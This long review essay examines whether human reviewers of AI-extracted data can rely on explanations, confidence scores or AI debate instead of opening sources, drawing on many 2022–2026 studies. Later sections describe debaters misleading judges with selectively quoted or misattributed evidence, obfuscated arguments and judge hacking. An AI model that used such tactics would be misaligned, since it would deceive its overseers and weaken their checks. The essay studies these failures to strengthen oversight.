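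People's accounts of their checking are a poor guide to how often they do it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Almost 95% said they verified its answers some of the time, and only 39 people said they never did. The researchers also interviewed eight people, one of whom said she would click on a source but probably not when she was in a rush. Reviewers with 1,000 entries to get through are usually in a rush, so they may skip the sources too.

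People may also check sources more when they know they are being watched. In an earlier part of Kim and colleagues' study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the rate of source clicking was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap. But an organisation that watches a few reviewers at work could easily overestimate how often the rest open the source, so it is better to have the review tool record each time a reviewer opens one.

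### When the source is available but unopened

An overseer has to compare reading the explanation instead of the sources with what reviewers actually do, and Kim and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. When the AI gave a wrong answer with links, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for those who didn't. Only a quarter opened one, so the average was about 27.4% (0.25 × 37.0 + 0.75 × 24.2). Without links, people reached the right answer 19.5% of the time.

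People therefore did about 8 percentage points worse without the links. Someone who assumed that everybody opened them would have expected a drop of 17.5 points. The larger figure may also be misleading, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. People who had links but didn't open them still did slightly better than people without any. Kim and colleagues suggest that the presence of sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking.

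If reviewers open only one source in ten, they are already relying on the explanation alone for the other nine, even if the organisation's written procedure requires a full check. Removing the links would then do little further harm, but this would be because the existing check is weak, and the explanations might still be unsafe to rely on. Before deciding to replace sources with explanations, an overseer should find out whether reviewers would look at the evidence if it were displayed better.

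An obvious first step is to show the evidence on the screen. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred source excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a trial on document extraction, reviewers who saw retrieved passages judged the AI's answers faster than reviewers who had the full document, and about as well.

The choice of passages matters, though. The DeepMind raters who benefited from quotations could also expand the full list of search results, so they weren't limited to what the AI had selected. Similarly, an extraction tool should show every passage that a separate search finds for the column, alongside the one the AI quotes. That would bring up the three deaths after treatment, for example. The tool should also show whole tables, since the 11 later withdrawals are in the same table as the 28.

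## Choosing how much reasoning to show

After putting the evidence on the screen, a designer still has to decide how much of the AI's reasoning to show beside it. For the entry of 212, a review tool could show the full reasoning trace, a short summary, a justification written afterwards, a plan with each step filled in, or only "94% confident". Several experiments from 2026 compare such displays, but most used logic or science problems instead of documents, and several were too small to support the claims in their abstracts.

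### Five ways to show an answer

The experiment by Palod and colleagues is closer to substitution than the others, because its participants had little besides the AI's answer and explanation to judge by. The 125 participants, 25 for each of five displays, were high-school graduates. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

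One group saw only R1's answer. Another also saw its full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which a second model wrote in under 250 words. For the fourth group, a model that had not seen the trace explained why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The fifth group saw arguments for and against the answer.

The paper reports precision and recall, from which we can work out how often each group accepted wrong answers. Recall here is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who saw only the answer would accept 60.9 of the right ones. Those make up 53.3% of all the answers they accept, so they would accept about 114 in total (60.9 / 0.533), of which about 53 are wrong.

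| What people saw | Right answers accepted (recall) | Accepted answers that were right (precision) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 55.4% | 52% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 57.9% | 55% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 75.0% | 56.2% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 59.1% | 47% |

Another table in the paper gives the last column directly, and its figures differ from these by about one point at most.

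Each group judged roughly 100 wrong answers. With so few, the gap between any two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points, so every difference in the last column could be due to chance, including the largest (58% against 47%). The real margin is probably wider, because each person made four of those judgements and some people accept answers more readily than others. A study would need around 200 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the gap between showing the answer alone and showing the arguments for and against.

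The evidence on right answers is slightly better. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and one-sided explanations raised it by 14, both just outside a margin of about 13. But results this close to the margin are weak evidence when four displays are each compared with the answer alone.

The abstract goes further, describing traces and after-the-fact explanations as "persuasive but not informative", and arguments for and against as the only display that genuinely helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The figures for traces don't fit that description. People who saw traces and people who saw arguments for and against both accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. People who saw traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The introduction also states that traces and after-the-fact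 explanations significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in the paper's table, false trust was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

Accepting fewer answers can still be an advantage. In a table of 1,000 entries with 80 errors, these rates would mean that readers shown arguments for and against miss about 7 fewer errors than readers shown traces, but make about 76 more unnecessary lookups. At ten hours per missed error and three minutes per lookup, that would save 67 hours and add 4 hours of lookups. The saving depends on an eight-point gap that may not exist, so it justifies a larger trial but not yet a decision to show arguments for and against.

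After each problem, people also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which came from a model that had no access to R1's reasoning, and for 56.5% of the traces. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and the published rates imply that they rejected only about 16% of the wrong ones. When they called a trace unhelpful, they rejected about 78% of the wrong answers. Some of this pattern is circular, because people rated the reasoning after deciding whether the answer was right. But a team that chose its display by these ratings would pick the one-sided explanation, the display with which people accepted wrong answers most often.

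### Plans and plain steps

A designer who shows some reasoning also has to choose a layout. Lim, Shin and Hong tested six layouts on 50 students in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in every layout, and the researchers kept 27 problems that it answered correctly in all six. They inserted a single error into some of the reasoning traces and asked the students whether each trace contained an error and, if so, in which step.

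| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Students found errors best in plain steps, but the plan was the most popular format. The preference for the plan was slight, although the abstract emphasizes the mismatch. Of the 50 students, 13 (26%) preferred the plan, 11 preferred plain steps, and 11 preferred subproblems. When asked which format best helped them detect errors, more students chose plain steps (16) than any other format.

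The difference in locating errors is more convincing. Each student judged one trace per format. The percentages match 21 out of 22 errors located for plain steps and 12 out of 21 for plans, a gap that chance would rarely produce. However, those 22 judgements covered only six different errors. The researchers also had to fit each error to the wording of each format, so those in the plain steps may have been easier to see. The false alarms match 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 26, a difference that could easily be chance.

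All the planted errors were wrong calculations or statements that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. A plan might work better for catching omissions. If it included the step "look for withdrawals after week 12" and nothing appeared under that heading, a reviewer might notice the gap. Lim and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the plan listed the right places to look. An overseer can ensure that by writing the list for each column instead of leaving it to the AI.

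### Traces, summaries and misplaced confidence

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 559 US adults answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a chatbot that got five of them right. The participants then estimated their own scores.

| Measure | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
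|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People with full traces did worse than both other groups, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the traces may not be the cause. GPT-5's traces aren't available, so this group used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have answered those less well. This group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer, and could continue without pressing it.

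The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust but made almost no difference to scores. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 questions to a gain of 0.2. Summaries could still be harmful, because the score combines the five questions the AI got right with the five it got wrong. If summaries made people follow the AI more often on both kinds of question, as explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, gains on the first kind could cancel out losses on the second.

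Participants also rated their confidence in each of their answers on a 100-point scale. When they saw the AI's answer alone, they were only 6.5 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The gap was 6.2 points with summaries and 4.7 with traces. If we pick one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one has the higher confidence about 59% of the time with the answer alone or a summary, and 56% with a trace, compared with 50% by chance.

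Telling reviewers to read the explanation and open the source if they have doubts works only if they have more doubts about the entries that are wrong. In this study, the connection between doubt and error was weak with every display. The participants were members of the public solving unfamiliar puzzles, so experienced reviewers may do better. An organisation can test this by asking its reviewers to rate their confidence in entries whose correct values it already knows.

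The participants' comments suggest why more reasoning didn't help. About 35% of those who saw traces and 28% of those who saw summaries said they mostly took the AI's answers, while 21% of the trace group and 29% of the summary group said they worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's. One in ten people in the trace group complained that the traces were too long or confusing, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them. Fernandes and colleagues recommend interfaces that ask people for their own reasoning before showing them the AI's. Their experiment didn't test this, since the trace group could read the AI's reasoning before committing to an answer.

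### How long an explanation should be

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied response length by asking 24 professionals to judge 15 AI responses to critical-thinking questions. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and seven reached a wrong conclusion.

| Length of response | Wrong responses caught (95% interval) | Right responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
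| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% |

The researchers had predicted that people would do best with medium responses, which makes the result a little more credible. But each question came with a response of only one length. There were seven wrong responses, two or three of each length, so a single easy question could account for the advantage.

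The planted errors were also unusual because the researchers changed only the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact. For example, an explanation might show that 240 − 28 = 212 and then give 221 as the answer. A reader can catch that by comparing the last two lines. Even the longest responses were well under the 250 words that Palod and colleagues allowed for a summary, so the study provides little evidence about traces that run to thousands of words.

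*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths on 301 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. It found that people relied on surface signals such as quotations when deciding whether to trust an explanation, but how well the AI had understood the question and how coherent its reasoning was were better predictors of a right answer. Quotations are still worth showing, since they helped the DeepMind raters. But a reviewer may take a quotation as a sign of accuracy without reading it, which is another reason to show the whole table or paragraph around it.

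### Explanations or confidence scores

A confidence score takes far less time to read than an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on LSAT questions and on visual puzzles in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. Twenty university students used each display, and each student answered ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly.

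Students answered the LSAT questions more accurately when they saw explanations. They got 48.5% right with the AI's answer alone, 47.0% when they also saw its confidence in each option, and 55.5% with explanations written by human experts. With the AI's own explanations they got more than 60%, which is better than the AI did by itself. Students who saw the AI's explanations were also the best at giving the right answer when the AI's was wrong.

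This is the most encouraging result for explanations among these studies, but it seems to conflict with the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which summaries didn't help on similar questions. The explanations may have helped here because the researchers asked the AI for a sentence or two about every option, which let students compare the options, whereas a summary of a trace mainly follows the model's route to one answer. Fok and Weld's conjecture about showing a path to every exit of a maze rests on the same idea. The studies differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess. In both studies, the question contained everything needed to answer it, which isn't the case when someone reads an explanation instead of a trial report.

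The order reversed on the visual puzzles, where students recovered from the AI's errors least often with explanations and most often with confidence scores. The paper's first version, *The Persuasion Paradox* (April 2026), reported this difference as statistically significant, but it gave the same test statistic (50.55) for recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. In the August revision, the difference in recovery is not significant (p = 0.055), and Cohen and colleagues describe the ranking as only descriptive.

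That p-value doesn't show that the displays work equally well. With 20 students and four wrong answers each, the experiment could miss a substantial difference. To keep the AI's accuracy at 60% for every display, the researchers also chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each one, so some groups may have had harder puzzles, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The puzzle experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that scores protect people better than explanations do.

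The two tasks used different kinds of confidence scores. For the puzzles, a network trained on them produced the scores, and it often spread its probability over several options, so students could see when it was unsure. For the LSAT questions, ChatGPT stated a number for each option when asked, and it often gave a very high one to a wrong answer. A confidence score can help a reviewer only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong.

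People respond to an AI's stated confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions with explanations, some of which ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt. The researchers added these sentences without regard to whether the explanation was correct. People accepted 96% of answers when the AI claimed to be certain, 91% when it made no claim, and 84% when it expressed doubt. These rates don't measure how often people caught errors, because an explanation could contain an error while its answer was correct. In the published example, the explanation places Miami in California, but the answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is correct.

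The data from *Show me the evidence* fit this pattern. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun reports that the type of explanation did not affect people's confidence in their decisions, but that people were more confident when the AI displayed high certainty.

*Seeing the Reasoning* also tested when to show the explanation. Acceptance was 89% when it appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when people had to click to see it. None of these differences was significant, but with only 22 or 23 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real one.

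### Using scores to choose which sources to open

An organisation can use confidence scores without showing them to reviewers. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the puzzle experiment under a rule that takes the AI's answer if its top score is more than 10 percentage points above the next one, and the student's answer otherwise. This would have given the highest accuracy of any condition. They applied the rule to answers already collected from 20 students, so the rule still needs testing on new people.

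For extraction, reviewers can similarly open the source for the entries with the lowest scores. Suppose the table has 80 errors among 1,000 entries, and reviewers spend ten hours checking the lowest-scoring 200 against the source. If those 200 contain 60 of the errors and reviewers catch 90% of them, they find 54. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the 200 entries contain about 16 errors and reviewers find about 14. An overseer can tell which case applies by sorting the entries from the source audit by score and counting the errors in each part of the list.

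### What to put on the review screen

The advice on stated confidence has the best support. Reviewers shouldn't see phrases such as "I am certain" or a percentage unless an audit has shown that the AI's confidence falls when it is wrong. A designer can instruct the model to leave these phrases out, or have software remove them. This takes almost no effort, and in the experiments, such statements consistently affected how people responded.

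Short, plain steps are a reasonable default format, with each figure next to the passage it came from. The entry of 212 needs three lines: 240 patients enrolled (page 4), 28 withdrew before week 12 (page 9), and 240 − 28 = 212. The direct evidence comes from one small experiment with a handful of planted errors, but it agrees with Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people over-rely less when checking takes little effort. If an entry has a few plausible values, the tool could also show each on its own line, such as 212 if only early withdrawals count and 201 if all of them do. This is more speculative, and it works only if the AI has found the later withdrawals.

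There is no good evidence that full traces help reviewers catch errors, and they take longer to read. They are more useful to whoever investigates a mistake afterwards, so the tool should store them when the developer provides them. Experiments by Si and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues also provide evidence against one-sided justifications, which makes the case against them stronger than it would be with Palod and colleagues' 58% alone.

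Nobody has established a best length for an explanation, so it makes more sense to decide sentence by sentence what to include. "Page 9 covers only the first 12 weeks" is worth the extra length because it gives the reviewer a reason to look further. "I reviewed the report carefully" adds nothing the reviewer can check.

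## Using opposing arguments in place of the source

No way of displaying an AI's reasoning can show reviewers a fact that the AI missed, such as the 11 later withdrawals. A second AI that has also read the trial report might find them, argue that the entry should be 201, and quote the line about withdrawals after week 12. The reviewer would then choose between two arguments instead of approving one, still without opening the report.

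In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs with the same information argue for different answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge without that information picks one. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors and omissions. The three researchers assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

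Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. Researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees does no better than chance. Someone reading a single AI's explanation is in a similar position to a judge in consultancy, although a real extraction tool is right far more often and isn't normally meant to mislead anyone.

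Unlike consultancy, debate gives the judge a case for each answer and each side's reply to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither AI sees what the other wrote. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from the replies. Palod and colleagues tested displays of arguments for and against, without such replies.

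### One question, argued two ways

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) mostly used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not. One question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to two Cuban agents. The right answer was that he wanted to use the agents as scapegoats, not, as the wrong answer had it, to have them cause trouble for the Americans.

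The debater with the wrong answer had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The opponent replied that the Cubans were later arrested and complained that a Russian had framed them. The judge at first gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. Then the opponent quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer, noting that this evidence came later in the story and that nobody had disputed it.

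Another judge had the same question in a consultancy, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The consultant kept returning to the line about disturbances. When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the consultant mentioned the arrests but not the planted invoice. After 11 rounds, the judge suspected that something was missing but still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence.

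Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so they may not be typical, but they show why an opponent can help. The line about disturbances, like the line about 28 withdrawals, is genuine and relevant but incomplete, and only someone who has read the rest of the document can point that out.

### What checked quotations rule out

In this experiment, the judge's screen highlighted text that came word for word from the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave AI debaters a similar tool in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if it matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. If a debater invented a sentence or changed a number in one, the judge could see that the quotation had failed the check.

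A debater could still misreport what a genuine quotation meant. In one of Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge had to decide what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. Paul says he is looking for a source of meat, and the narrator says that he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's words exactly but attributed them to Paul. The opponent objected, but kept repeating a quotation that didn't show who was speaking. The judge leaned towards the wrong answer, with 55% confidence, because the long quotation was verified. The equivalent mistake with a trial report would be to quote a real figure from the wrong treatment group. Showing the whole table would expose that mistake, but checking that the quoted text appears in the report would not.

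Khan and colleagues also tried removing either the quotations or the arguments, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy fell when debaters had only arguments, but was much higher with only quotations than with both. This agrees with the DeepMind experiment, in which quotations helped raters and a display of opposing arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. A review tool might therefore work better if it showed the strongest quotations for each value without the arguments. Khan and colleagues did not test that display on people.

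### How much of the source's value debate recovers

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and a question with two possible answers. Quotations supporting each answer made workers more accurate, but adding a written argument for each didn't help further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the group added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

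Those judges could search the story themselves, so they depended less on what the debaters told them. The later experiments hid it completely. To see how much of the source's value debate recovers, we can divide the improvement from debate by the improvement from having the full text:

(accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy with no help)

| Experiment | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text | Share recovered by debate |
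|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (earlier study) | Up to 97% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 63% |

Only the last row has a measured figure for the full text. The 97% is almost certainly too high because it relies on the 89% from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader in that study had answered correctly. If people with the text would have answered every question correctly, debate recovered 70%. By the same calculation, consultancy recovered 56% in the first row, between 45% and 62% in the second, and 13% in the third.

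Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 was the debater. Judges were right 78% of the time with AI debates and 80% with AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less evidence than people did, often repeated itself, and argued poorly for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues got better results a few months later by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. With an AI judge, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to fewer. If this pattern holds for human judges, relying on a single AI's explanation becomes riskier as models get more persuasive.

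Judges' confidence also helped indicate which verdicts were right. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, people were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An overseer could accept verdicts like these and check the rest against the source. This result is more encouraging than that of Fernandes and colleagues' logic experiment, in which confidence was barely related to accuracy. But in Michael and colleagues' debates, even verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

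These experiments make debate look more useful for data extraction than it would be, for two reasons. The first is reading time. Khan and colleagues' transcripts could run to 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, while looking up the entry in the trial report takes three. A full debate can save time only when the source is much harder to search than a trial report, or when the reviewer isn't allowed to see it.

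In the experiments, one debater also always argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong answer. In a table with 920 right entries and 80 wrong ones, an AI that had to oppose every entry would argue for a false value 920 times. If reviewers judged 88% of the debates correctly, they would miss about 10 errors and reject about 110 right entries, which would take 5.5 hours to look up. Even this estimate assumes that the opposing AI finds the right value for all 80 errors.

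### Judges who already have an opinion

Readers of an unfamiliar story have no prior opinion about why Pashkov sold the guns, but experts often already have opinions about the claims they review. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks, before and after a debate or a consultancy. Both used GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite.

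| Judges' views | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both people with mainstream views and sceptics. People with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

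The paper also breaks down the consultancy results by whether the consultant argued for the right answer. From this breakdown, we can calculate that judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and rejected it only 37% of the time when it was wrong. These are the two rates that matter for a reviewer, and they are close to the 87% and 35% that Si and colleagues found for people reading ChatGPT's explanations. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after a consultant argued against it.

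Carro, Mester and colleagues found something similar on less familiar subjects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They collected 507 human judgements on claims about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and nobody had a hidden text to quote from. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

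The rise with debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged in the main debate condition and 80 in the consultancy. The two groups finished 9 points apart, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Two other groups, which read debates before discussing them, improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. All three debate groups improved, but the benefit may well be smaller than 16 points. Even after a debate, people were wrong about four times in ten, so debate alone would be a poor substitute for a source they could check.

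Weaker AI judges gained little from debate. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training. An organisation that wants to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge therefore can't assume that the results for human judges will carry over.

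### A critic that is free to agree

An opponent that must always disagree wastes effort disputing correct answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a form of debate in which one AI proposes an answer and another, the critic, may agree or disagree. A weaker AI then judges whether the answer is correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem.

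Debate beat consultancy in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about the same share of right answers. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help on the programming problems, so the gain came from independent criticism, not just from more text.

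In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. In one unsuccessful combination, the judge did its own checking in 82% of the consultancies it got right but in only 31% of the debates it got right. Having a critic seems to have made the judge less careful. The study can't show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more, because it covered only five combinations and both were lacking in two of them.

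Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first message provided almost all of the benefit. Verdicts after the first message matched those after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For extraction, this suggests a design that takes much less work than a debate. A critic reads the trial report, accepts most entries with a word, and objects to the entry 212 with one line that the reviewer can check in seconds: "Page 9 also lists 11 withdrawals between week 12 and week 24."

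The judges were all AI models, so this design still needs a test with people. An overseer can check the two conditions beforehand by using entries with known correct values and counting how many errors the critic finds that reviewers miss on their own, and how often reviewers open the passage it cites. Reviewers who accept the critic's objections without opening the passage are still relying on an AI's word instead of checking the source.

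### Facts that neither AI mentions

If both AIs overlook the later withdrawals, neither will argue for 201. Supporters of debate reply that each side gains by revealing whatever hurts the other, so an omission goes uncorrected only if both sides miss it. This is a good response to the worry that an AI might hide a fact on purpose, but it helps less with honest mistakes, since two copies of a model may misread the same table in the same way.

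The hidden-text experiments partly avoided this problem, because the researchers always assigned one debater to defend the right answer. Even so, in 11 of the 24 debates (46%) that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, that debater failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak argument for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. Elasky and colleagues' critics had to find the errors themselves, and most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong answers.

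An overseer can make shared mistakes less likely by using a critic from a different developer and having it fill in the entry before it sees the first AI's answer. None of these experiments measured how much this helps. The two AIs can also agree on a wrong entry, so somebody still has to open the source for a random sample of the entries they agree on.

### Arguments too long to refute

A debater may also make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that the opponent can't find the faulty one. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong, but the judge sees only a detailed case on one side and a general denial on the other. One proposed remedy, prover-estimator debate, changes the rules to make such arguments less effective, but the work on it so far is mainly mathematical. Michael and colleagues hope that judges would at least be unsure in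 such cases, so that an organisation could send the claim to an expert. They acknowledge that this requires judges' high confidence to be trustworthy, and in their study it often wasn't.

Length limits make it harder to hide an error, but they also restrict the honest side. In the Tangier debate, each argument could have at most 150 words, too few to quote the whole conversation. This is a smaller problem for most extracted entries, which depend on a few figures and a definition, than for a conclusion that rests on eight trials and a long statistical analysis. The sources for such a conclusion also take the longest to read, and they are the ones reviewers would most like to avoid reading.

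### Exploiting the judge

Debaters can win by persuading the judge of a wrong answer. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 9 of the 24 debates they got wrong, and the dishonest debater played on a false intuition in 7 of the 24. Khan and colleagues' AI judges preferred longer arguments, were influenced by which answer came first, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. An AI trained to win debates could learn to exploit such habits, a problem known as judge hacking.

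Some biases have simple remedies. Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments and had AI judges read each debate twice, the second time with the order reversed. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that debate can also help people whose prior beliefs bias them in different directions. But their debaters weren't trained to exploit those beliefs, so the results don't show what would happen if they were.

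Using several judges may also help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts into group votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. These votes reused the judgements of people from the other conditions, so they aren't independent confirmation. Discussion among the judges after a debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. An organisation that pays for more than one reviewer should therefore collect their verdicts separately. It also has to consider the total time, because three reviewers reading a four-minute debate spend 12 minutes on an entry that one person could look up in three.

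## Running a trial that could show the substitution is safe

Only a trial can show how many more errors the organisation's own reviewers would miss without the source. A small trial is enough to reveal serious harm, but showing that there is little or no harm takes a different design and many more judgements.

The best trial to copy so far is in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They gave 162 people a table of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, five per article, such as the study's location and main finding. On average, 30% were wrong. A third of the people could open the full article, a third saw three passages that a search program had picked out, and a third saw an AI's explanation.

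### The design, in order

The trial should start with a random sample of the entries reviewers have to approve, including every kind of column. In the CSIRO trial, the display made no clear difference to accuracy on short facts such as a location. But on answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to the animal, people with explanations did worse than people with the full text. This split by type of answer was exploratory, but a trial that used only dates and place names could easily have missed the harm.

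A trial can use data from projects already under way. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two extraction methods within six ongoing systematic reviews, covering 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. When an AI extracted the data and a person verified it, 91.0% of elements were accurate, compared with 89.0% when people did all the work. The study didn't test skipping the source, but its adjudicators didn't know which method had produced each entry, and any trial should blind them in the same way.

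The trial also needs wrong entries, starting with real ones found by the same blind search as in the source audit. A good tool won't make enough mistakes for a trial, so the rest should be seeded errors that resemble the real ones. The choice of errors can decide the result, because planting only obvious errors will produce a reassuringly high catch rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was two points off, 41% when it was three points off and 55% when it was four.

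Irons and colleagues asked a model for "plausible but incorrect answers", and it produced errors such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A reader can catch that error by glancing at the article, but the 11 missing patients in our example are much harder to spot. The explanations may also have been too helpful. The researchers told the AI to justify each answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and they kept those explanations. An extraction tool rarely explains why its own entry is wrong.

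A better way to seed the entry of 212 is to delete the later withdrawals from the AI's copy of the report and give reviewers the intact report. The AI then arrives at 212 in its usual way and writes its usual explanation.

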